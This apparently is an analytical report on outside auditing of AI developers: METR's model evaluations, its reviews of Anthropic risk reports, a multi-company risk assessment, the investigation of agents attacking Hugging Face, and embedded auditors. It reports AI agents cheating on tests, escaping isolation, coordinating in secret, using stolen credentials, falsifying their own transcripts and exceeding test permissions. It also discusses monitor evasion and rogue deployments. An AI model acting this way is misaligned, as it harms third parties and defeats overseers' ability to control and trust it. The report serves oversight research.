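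Much of the work is therefore deciding which successes are real. OpenAI reports that METR's first estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, was roughly 13 hours, and fell to about 6 after people reviewed the runs and removed the ones in which the model had cheated. OpenAI wants evaluators to check for cheating every time, and to look for refusals, test questions that the model saw in training, tasks that nobody could solve, and deliberate underperformance. It also wants them to report what they checked and how the checks affected the score.

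METR's own measurement did not settle whether GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. METR still judged that it could not, and that it was below the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it, so part of the evidence came from the developer. METR was open about this and the conclusion may well be right, but it gives less assurance than a successful measurement would have.

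OpenAI also told METR about incidents when the model had misbehaved, including some OpenAI had found by monitoring the model's use inside the company. METR was somewhat reassured, because a company that catches cheating and concealment and reports them to an outsider would probably notice something worse. But METR said it might worry *more* if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. The reassurance also depends on OpenAI having told METR about the incidents that mattered.

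METR then wrote up its findings, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before METR could publish it.

On 22 September 2026 METR published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. METR lists this evaluation and the one of GPT-5.6 Sol as partnerships with the developer, but different work led up to each. The list includes a partnership evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 on 4 April 2025, but from then until the end of June 2026 it includes four OpenAI models and no others from Anthropic. The list is incomplete, since METR says elsewhere that it measured the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 during 2025. Even so, METR's published work with Anthropic in that period was mainly reading the company's arguments about risk. By the time it tested Opus 5.5, METR had reviewed three of those arguments and knew a good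 deal about how Anthropic trains and monitors its models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got some of the same background, in a shorter form, from the questionnaire.

METR is usually one of several assessors. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI arranged for outside teams to test the model on long autonomous work, scheming, planning biology lab work, and cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), each team used its own methods. OpenAI gave the teams early checkpoints and a selection of its own results to show them roughly what improvements to expect. Where necessary, it also agreed not to keep any data from their tests, which helps auditors keep their questions out of future training sets.

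### Reviewing a developer's methods

Some experiments are too large for outsiders to repeat. In 2025 OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone could download. It wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further, so it did such training itself, aiming for the highest capability it could reach in areas such as biology and cyberattacks. Few organisations outside the major developers have the computers and expertise for this, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results.

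The review took several weeks. OpenAI shared records of test runs and training details, and the assessors sent back structured recommendations. OpenAI changed the final training process in response. It recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and why it had rejected the others, in its paper on the experiments and in the model's system card. METR, one of the reviewers, published its own summary of its recommendations and how OpenAI followed up. Readers can therefore see what advice the company turned down, which is rarely possible when an auditor comments on a draft in private.

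The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, sorts outside work by purpose in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). In "confirmation", the assessor checks whether the developer tested properly and drew the right conclusions. The assessor might rerun the developer's tests, review the methods, or examine the whole argument from evidence to conclusion, which the Forum calls a holistic review. In "robustness" work, the assessor applies its own methods, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. In "supplementation", outsiders provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

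A methodology review can find a test that measures the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test of pathogen knowledge, which might show an ability to make biological weapons or merely a good grasp of microbiology. A reviewer can spot this flaw from the documents, preferably while the developer can still change the design. But a reviewer who only reads about a test will not find mistakes in how the developer ran it. The gpt-oss assessors had records of actual runs, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

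OpenAI hopes to use methodology reviews in other cases where it would be impractical for outsiders to run the tests. This is reasonable for a very large experiment, but the developer usually decides what is impractical. It could fix a shortage of computers, for instance, by lending outsiders some of its own. If developers chose methodology reviews whenever a test was expensive or awkward to host, outsiders would do less testing than they could.

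OpenAI also uses what it calls subject-matter expert probing. For ChatGPT Agent and later GPT-5, it invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only version of the model. The specialists rated how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice, and commented in detail on where it gave real step-by-step help. OpenAI counted the ratings as part of its own assessment for the release. The specialists supplied evidence rather than a verdict, so their work is closest to what the Forum calls supplementation.

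The Frontier Model Forum's categories are useful, but they cover approaches that its members have "used or considered", without specifying which member did which. The Forum allows a developer's own staff to carry out an open-ended assessment if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. Its advice on working relations is sensible but general: reviewers and developers should agree on a defined scope of work, set up clear channels of communication, and exchange several rounds of comments. It also advises developers to provide only the minimum information necessary, which is harder to apply because the two sides may not know at the start what will be necessary. METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report shows how this can happen.

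### The first review of an Anthropic risk report

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic was drafting a report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that its models might take on their own and that could contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented this work as practice for duties the company might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks. The models were already in public use. A few METR employees had commented informally on early drafts as individuals.

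METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process in unusual detail in an appendix. The official review began on 20 August, when Anthropic gave a small team at METR the complete draft and the redactions it planned for the public version. The team could discuss the draft with Anthropic's staff in a shared channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. This was an improvement on the earlier period when, by one participant's account, the contacts at both organisations kept changing.

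Soon afterwards, Anthropic sent METR a draft of a second review, by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team. It also shared sample data from its tests of the models' alignment, along with the internal evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds. Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early checkpoint of the same model, so the two auditors could compare findings about one developer. Confidentiality agreements can easily prevent such exchanges.

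METR then asked Anthropic to fill in an "assurance checklist", which METR had first used with OpenAI for GPT-5. The checklist lists the assumptions on which the auditor's conclusion depends, and the developer says whether it can confirm each one and briefly explains why. For example, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability, that METR had seen the raw reasoning and not a summary, and that METR had been told about all of the model's important abilities. METR has published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

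A company can answer such questions wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, so METR tried to check the answers. It asked Anthropic to make the answers visible to Anthropic employees, who might notice an error. It also got permission to interview employees who had *not* seen the answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers who knew the subject, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it finished its review, and that person's account did not differ substantially from the company's. The method seems sound, since it is harder for a company to give a false answer when it doesn't know whom the auditor will ask, but one interview is a very small test of it.

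METR learned more from asking follow-up questions. It requested further details on five points:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors
- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model
- how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models
- whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought
- whether any employee had reported concerns about the risk report or the documents behind it

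The question about the chain of thought had the largest effect. Training pressure on the chain of thought can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. Anthropic had stated in the checklist that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests the first answer was dishonest, and whoever gave it may not have known. But if METR had accepted the checklist without asking for details, both the report and the review would have relied on a doubtful claim.

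Anthropic explained how it had estimated computing power, but METR could not verify the estimates directly. Anthropic's researchers also helped METR decide against running one test. METR had considered testing Anthropic's monitors on METR's own collection of examples of bad behaviour. After consulting the researchers, it dropped the idea for a good technical reason, because the examples did not closely match what the monitors were meant to detect.

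METR sorted its objections into minor issues, significant ones, and critical ones that would probably change the main conclusion. An earlier version of its review had 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version has 3 significant and 9 minor. METR says Anthropic dealt with many of the original issues, although some of the issues in the published version were new. One of the three significant issues was that the model might recognise tests more easily than Anthropic believed. None of the issues was critical, and METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. On 28 October 2025, almost ten weeks after the review began, Anthropic published the risk report together with its internal review and METR's.

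### What changed in the later reviews

METR reviewed two more Anthropic documents in the first half of 2026.

| Date of review | What METR reviewed | Versions covered by the published reviews | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Final draft only | Agreed that the risk was low |
| 12 March 2026 | Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February version and 3 March version | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and found several supporting claims weak |
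| 8 May 2026 | Section on automated research in the February 2026 risk report | Original, and a version with planned changes | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate |

The most useful change came in March, when METR (2026) published two reviews, one of the report as it first arrived and one of a revised version, and recommended that readers use the first. METR did the same in May. In 2025 it had assessed only the last draft, so readers could learn from a footnote how many problems METR had found earlier, but not exactly what they were or how Anthropic had fixed them. A developer that can revise its report before the auditor's verdict comes out benefits from the auditor's corrections and gets a cleaner result. When both reviews are public, readers can see how good the developer's unaided work was and what the auditor's criticism achieved.

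For the May review, METR also used some non-public material it had received for an earlier one, along with new material from Anthropic. In the March review, it drew on its own measurements, including its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon and early results from tests it had not yet released. An auditor without this earlier work would need longer to reach the same point, which gives Anthropic and METR a practical reason to keep working together.

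METR criticised Anthropic's evidence more sharply in May than in March. In March it mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how well the company's alignment tests would detect misbehaviour. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. In May it criticised a survey of how Anthropic's employees used the model, which the company had cited as evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys.

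METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because, since the model's release, METR's own tests had suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in important fields, and there had been no public reports of it automating one. In the March review, METR similarly wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

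In all three reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk is very low, but by May it no longer endorsed Anthropic's argument for that conclusion, which is the more important finding. The later reviews also relied on evidence that did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. A review based on later evidence can improve the developer's next report, but it can't show that the developer had adequate grounds for its decision at the time.

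Three reviews are too few to tell why the criticism sharpened. METR may have grown more confident, or Anthropic's evidence on automated research may have been weaker than its evidence on sabotage. The narrower scope probably also contributed, since in May METR could concentrate on one section instead of an argument covering nine routes to catastrophe.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report were also narrower in scope. METR reviewed two sections separately, publishing its review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October and its review of the section on automated research on 5 November. These brought its reviews of Anthropic's reports to four in 2026, up from one in 2025.

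### Assessing four companies at once

A review of one company's report shows little about other companies. It also usually covers a model that the company is releasing or has released, though developers use their newest models internally before release. In late 2025, METR announced a plan to regularly assess each company as a whole for the risk of losing control of its AI systems, and then combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. METR said the idea came from its work on GPT-5.

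The first exercise covered February and March 2026, and METR published the *Frontier Risk Report* on 19 May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's list of model evaluations names only OpenAI and Anthropic as partners, so METR had published no joint evaluations of that kind with Google or Meta. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), says it advised on the structure of the pilot and on negotiating the agreements. The agreements provided for access to each company's models, a review of non-public information, a private report for each company, and one public report on the findings from all four.

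METR collected much of the non-public information through a questionnaire. It served a similar purpose to the assurance checklist, but METR now needed answers about whole companies as well as single models. METR used the companies' accounts of how they used AI agents internally, how they monitored them and what incidents they had seen, along with statements that the companies had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. If four companies answer the same questions, the auditor can compare the answers and notice when one is vaguer than the rest. The answers can also be reused, as in June, when OpenAI only had to update some of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they are still the companies' own statements, and Anthropic's correction about its chain of thought in 2025 shows that a company can get one wrong in good faith.

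METR also tested the companies' most capable internal models. It says it used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, such as working out how to imitate sunlight. It combined the results with information from the companies to assess what harm AI agents inside a company could do, whether they might attempt it, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them.

Each company then received a private report. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a web page that collects METR's posts about the project, indicates that participants could then approve which non-public evidence METR used. A private report lets a company correct factual errors and learn about its own weaknesses without embarrassment. It also means METR may know more about a company than it can publish, and readers have to accept some conclusions without seeing all the evidence.

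METR had deeper access at some companies than at others. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks and tested its monitoring systems directly. The other evidence about monitoring that METR describes mostly came from the companies themselves. METR's description of the report as "the most rigorous independent assessment" of its kind comes from a progress report for its supporters, though no earlier exercise is known to have covered as many companies.

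Participation was voluntary, which affects what the results can show. A pilot can persuade cautious companies to join by letting them withdraw without a public announcement. This makes joining much less risky for a developer's lawyers, and without it the sample might have been even smaller. But if companies can see their private reports before deciding whether to stay, those with the worst results have the strongest reason to withdraw.

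If six companies started an assessment and two quietly withdrew after METR found serious weaknesses at both, the public report would describe only the four with decent safeguards. Readers would get too favourable an impression of the industry, even if every sentence in the report were true. There is no evidence that this happened in 2026. METR's summary names the four participants but does not say how many companies it approached or how many started. METR's website also lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted frontier risk assessments. That may have been a separate project, so the listing does not show that Amazon joined the 2026 exercise and left.

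The absence of some companies from the sample affects some of METR's findings more than others. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The missing companies don't make this finding less worrying, because it applies even to companies willing to let an auditor in. METR also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company. That conclusion depends on the safeguards and people at each company, so it does not extend to a company that never took part or left early.

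METR could help readers by stating how many companies began each exercise, even without naming them, although there are so few frontier developers that the number alone might identify a company. Repeating the exercise should also help, because people will probably ask why a company that took part in one round is missing from the next. METR lists a second exercise, which ran from August to October 2026.

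## What happens when auditors are called in after an incident?

Auditors and developers can plan a pre-release test or an industry-wide assessment months ahead, but incidents happen without notice. Auditors who test a model produce their own evidence and can repeat a test if the result looks odd. After an incident, they rely on existing evidence, which they can't reproduce and most of which the developer holds. Auditors also have little time, because other companies want to know whether they are at risk and because records get lost.

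The best-documented case is an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards when AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

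### The investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI divided up the investigation. Its staff reconstructed the agents' activity, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped check their understanding of what the agents did in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks. METR and Redwood Research assessed how the models behaved, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* drew on their work.

The outside team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started work on its premises that evening. They originally planned to spend two days there, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI first gave them part of the message board and about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, then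 about 200 more transcripts when they asked. The full set of 1.2 million board entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files, arrived late on the last day of that first visit. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month, for a total of six days.

On the second visit, the team tested whether the transcripts were complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It had earlier said that collecting a fuller set would take too long, but it then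 supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that the team could understand. With about 1,300 transcripts altogether, the team could trace 99 of 100 messages.

Other investigators could copy this test. An auditor normally cannot tell what a developer has left out, but here the team could check one set of records against another. Both sets came from OpenAI, so the test would be weaker against a developer determined to hide something. Hugging Face, the victim, also had its own records, and its account of when it cut off the agents' access matched the transcripts.

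The additional records changed the findings. The team learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. More than 7% of the transcripts were affected, though every case the team found was a small and obvious experiment. Investigators of AI agents therefore have to ask whether the agents have tampered with the evidence, as well as whether the developer has withheld any.

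A developer's reasonable precautions can also erase evidence or make it inaccessible. On 6 July, while fixing an earlier security problem, OpenAI replaced an internal system with a fresh copy, which erased the messages that agents had left on a previous board. After the attack, it deactivated and encrypted the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, so the investigators could not run that model to see whether it would behave the same way again. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either.

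### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The team gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed other agents and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of the model worth about $400,000. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

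The AI analysts were poor investigators. One overlooked a large amount of data in a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. In one case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the AI analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, which the team had asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the plan.

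GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, making up about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They also wrote that an investigation this large would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

Some of the team's findings depend more on the AI's judgment than others. The number of messages comes largely from simple text searches, and team members checked many important episodes by reading the passages themselves. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is less secure because it depends on the AI having recognised deception across all the transcripts, and the team said it could not rule out worse cases. Having another company's model read a sample would have been a useful check, although OpenAI might not have wanted to show its agents'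 reasoning to a rival's system.

The access did produce one important correction. Early accounts, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. After studying the agents' raw reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring system. Hugging Face's forensic analysis had counted about 17,600 automated actions, but a record of actions alone could hardly have shown why the agents took them.

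### What METR had proposed

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a general proposal for such investigations. METR wanted developers to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents acted against human intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would lead those investigations, or at least review them thoroughly.

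The proposal has two groups of questions. The first covers what happened: which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second covers whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address its causes. METR expected that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower first investigation could give the public and other interested parties the basic facts sooner.

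| | METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, in three visits |
| Models | Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main model |
| Records | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July |
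| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Training | Search the training data for similar behaviour, and ideally retrain without parts of it | Out of scope |
| Remedies | Judge whether they address the causes | Out of scope |

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal and concerned the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. It had, because agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into by the required method. The question was fair, but the answer also shifts some of the blame from OpenAI's models to a test that other people designed.

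The agreement left out three of METR's topics: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's researchers gave the team evidence on the first topic when they said that these models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The dates in scope ran only from 26 June to 13 July, so they excluded the earlier message boards and the agents' later compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems.

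The narrow scope limited who could use the findings. In a letter of 30 July, the American advocacy group ARI (2026) called for a thorough investigation, supported by independent auditors, to inform further executive action by the US government. An official considering such action would presumably want to know why OpenAI's safeguards had failed and whether the new ones were adequate, but the investigators' agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's plans to improve them. OpenAI addressed the failure in its own report, which the investigators did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.

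OpenAI's approach can reasonably be defended. METR had said that a quick, narrow investigation could be useful, and OpenAI let outsiders investigate while its own staff were still working out what had happened. It also supplied more data each time the team showed a need for it. But OpenAI decided how far the investigation went at each stage, and it could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. The private report contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version to protect its intellectual property.

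Wijk and colleagues also knew that a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They acknowledged that this had affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. A reader can reasonably trust the main facts while suspecting that a team with a legal right to investigate would have worded some passages more sharply.

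### Anthropic's agreement with METR

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found the three break-ins by Claude models that it reported on 30 July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search had relied on AI agents and had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access.

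Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic was again relying on its own model to judge its own model's behaviour, so an outside check would still be valuable.

By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information with it. These terms are closer to METR's July proposal than OpenAI's terms were. The wider range of transcripts lets METR at least investigate whether the incidents were part of a pattern, which it could not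 do at OpenAI. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that in October Anthropic also agreed to let METR publish assessments of incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, as part of a broader arrangement for auditors working inside the company.

As of 23 November 2026, METR's list of publications contained no report on these incidents. That was almost eleven weeks after Anthropic announced the agreement, but the work may have started later or the two sides may have extended it. METR published a report on 5 November about Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from the investigation of the incidents. Until the incident report appears, outsiders cannot tell whether METR's better terms have led to better answers.

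### When outside testing causes the harm

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner, the evaluation company Irregular. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error in Irregular's environment left Claude online.

OpenAI's models had a similar accident in Irregular's tests. In a post of 4 August on outside cyber evaluations, OpenAI (2026) described an exercise whose fictional target happened to share its name with a real internet domain. The test should have been offline, but a configuration error let the model reach the real website and break into it, apparently treating the site as part of the exercise. Irregular told OpenAI about the problem on 29 July. At the time of the post, the review was still going on and had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

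In the third case, the UK AI Security Institute had given the models internet access deliberately, not through a configuration error, so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a real attacker's. It told them which simulated networks they could attack, but not explicitly what they were allowed to do on the open internet. The institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the test, and later named the lack of explicit rules as a possible cause. Two of the events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real outside accounts and services without permission. The rest involved another developer's models, and Anthropic has said that its Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the institute's testing.

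In all these tests, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards so that the testers could measure their underlying ability. Only the test environment and the instructions were left to contain the models. The developer knows most about what the model can do, while the partner controls the environment, so each can easily assume that the other has dealt with the risk.

The two developers explained the incidents differently. OpenAI attributed them to the combination of test configurations, controls and the models' growing abilities, and in Irregular's case it stressed the configuration error and the model's mistaken belief. Anthropic also mentioned the error in its partner's environment, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes its incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness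 to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's explanation seems more complete, because a configuration error explains how a model reached the internet but not why the models in the institute's tests, which had permission to be online, did things that nobody had authorised.

Some incidents were noticed much sooner than others. The institute's test began on 25 July, and its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff contained the activity within about an hour, but the institute didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for around seven months. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment. With so few specialised auditors, there is a risk that one faulty set-up can affect several developers at once.

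Irregular paused the affected tests, added safeguards to its environment and began writing a paper on how to contain models during cyber evaluations. The institute stopped the related tests and isolated the machines. On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review but did not set out any new contract terms. The review would cover how OpenAI identifies high-risk tests and agrees their scope, and what it expects of partners on isolation, monitoring and credential handling. It would also cover when a test must stop and how quickly each side must report an incident. OpenAI also planned to bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers to work on shared practices.

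Better isolation would probably have prevented the accidents in Irregular's environment. It would not have helped at the UK institute, which wanted its models online and needed clearer limits on what they could do there. OpenAI's review would also cover how it decides on partners' requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. These incidents give developers good reason to examine such requests closely, but if they refuse too readily, auditors won't have the conditions they need to find out what a model can do.

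## What access do auditors placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI have?

An embedded auditor is an employee of an auditing organization who works inside the developer, on its systems, for an agreed period. METR had tried this on a small scale before the autumn of 2026. One of its researchers spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the company's monitoring, and the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. In September both companies promised outside evaluators broader and longer-lasting access, but the terms each later agreed to were very different.

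### The case for embedding

Apollo Research argued for placing auditors inside AI developers in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo argues that this is too late, because a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it. During that time, a misaligned model could start a rogue deployment or tamper with the training of its successor. Outsiders also learn little from testing a model about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs and what staff do after an alarm. Apollo's third reason is that a model may recognize when it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness.

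The Hugging Face attack supports the point about timing, because most of the agents ran on a research model during internal tests. Outsiders who tested only the models OpenAI was about to release could not have found the problem.

Apollo concludes that outside testing requires embedded evaluators with access equivalent to an employee's. The attack doesn't quite prove this, since a developer could send early checkpoints and monitoring logs to auditors working from their own offices. The better argument for being on site is that auditors can learn about things they would not have known to ask for. For instance, an auditor who had talked to OpenAI's researchers in June might have heard about the agents' unauthorised message boards weeks before the attack, though the auditor might also have missed the danger.

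Apollo Research has a separate argument for letting outsiders review training runs. It concedes that developers know their own runs far better than any outsider could, but says that understanding how scheming emerges probably takes different skills from building models. Companies also don't compete on detecting scheming, so one outside group could gather the specialists and spread their work over several developers. The group could examine sensitive material and publish only its conclusion, which would make a developer's claim more credible without revealing the developer's secrets. Apollo says this works only if such reviews become normal practice rather than a one-off arrangement with a single cooperative company. Apollo had an interest in the argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself.

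### The September pledges

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by pledging to do the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as pledging "employee-like access" to internal company systems.

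Others write "employee-level", and neither phrase has an agreed meaning. Employees don't see everything either, and a risk assessor sees different things from a salesperson. But most employees can read internal messages, ask colleagues questions without prior approval, and stay long enough to learn how the company works. Critics later judged OpenAI's arrangements by roughly these features.

On 22 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including allowing time to fix problems before findings are published. Anthropic and OpenAI then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic describes as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company can do that without giving them the same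 access as an employee, so OpenAI could honor the accord without fulfilling Altman's promise.

### The summer pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI had already hosted a small trial of embedding, the exercise in which one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research red-teamed its monitoring of AI agents and found several new weaknesses. The two worked at the company from 21 July to 11 August 2026, used company devices and had escorts. (METR's updates record the exercise as finished in October, so the time on site was evidently only part of it.)

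These conditions suit a narrow technical task, such as looking for gaps in a monitor, which requires the monitor, some records and a few people who can explain them. They would suit a wider inquiry much less well, because an employee is unlikely to raise a private worry in front of an escort, and three weeks is a short time to discover what a company has failed to mention. The pilot also overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation, which began on 29 July under separate terms.

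### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish all the relevant information, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It hoped to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

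The negotiations had been difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites the agency's report from earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. If employees do so, this could be more useful to METR than any particular document. METR managed only one interview for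 its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report.

According to Reuters, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Without customer data, METR can't check for itself how Claude behaves with paying users, but it can still study Claude's work inside the company, where a rogue deployment would begin. Legal privilege protects communications between a company and its lawyers, and could cover some of what staff write after an incident if lawyers direct the response.

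Architecture, the design of the network, is a valuable trade secret and has little to do with whether staff follow their procedures, but it matters for some safety questions. For example, if a design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, the chain of thought would be a poorer guide to what the model was doing. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that a general sticking point is that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging risk.

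UA.News lists the same three categories but describes them as material that Anthropic can ask METR to remove from its reports. If that is right, METR might be allowed to look at the architecture but not to write about it. Reuters' version is probably more reliable, since UA.News is retelling another outlet's story.

The six must also keep what they learn separate from METR's other work, including the investigation of Anthropic's four incidents and assessments of Anthropic's competitors. Like METR's general confidentiality rules, this separation protects Anthropic's secrets from METR staff working inside OpenAI. It also means the people best able to compare the two companies may not be free to discuss them with each other.

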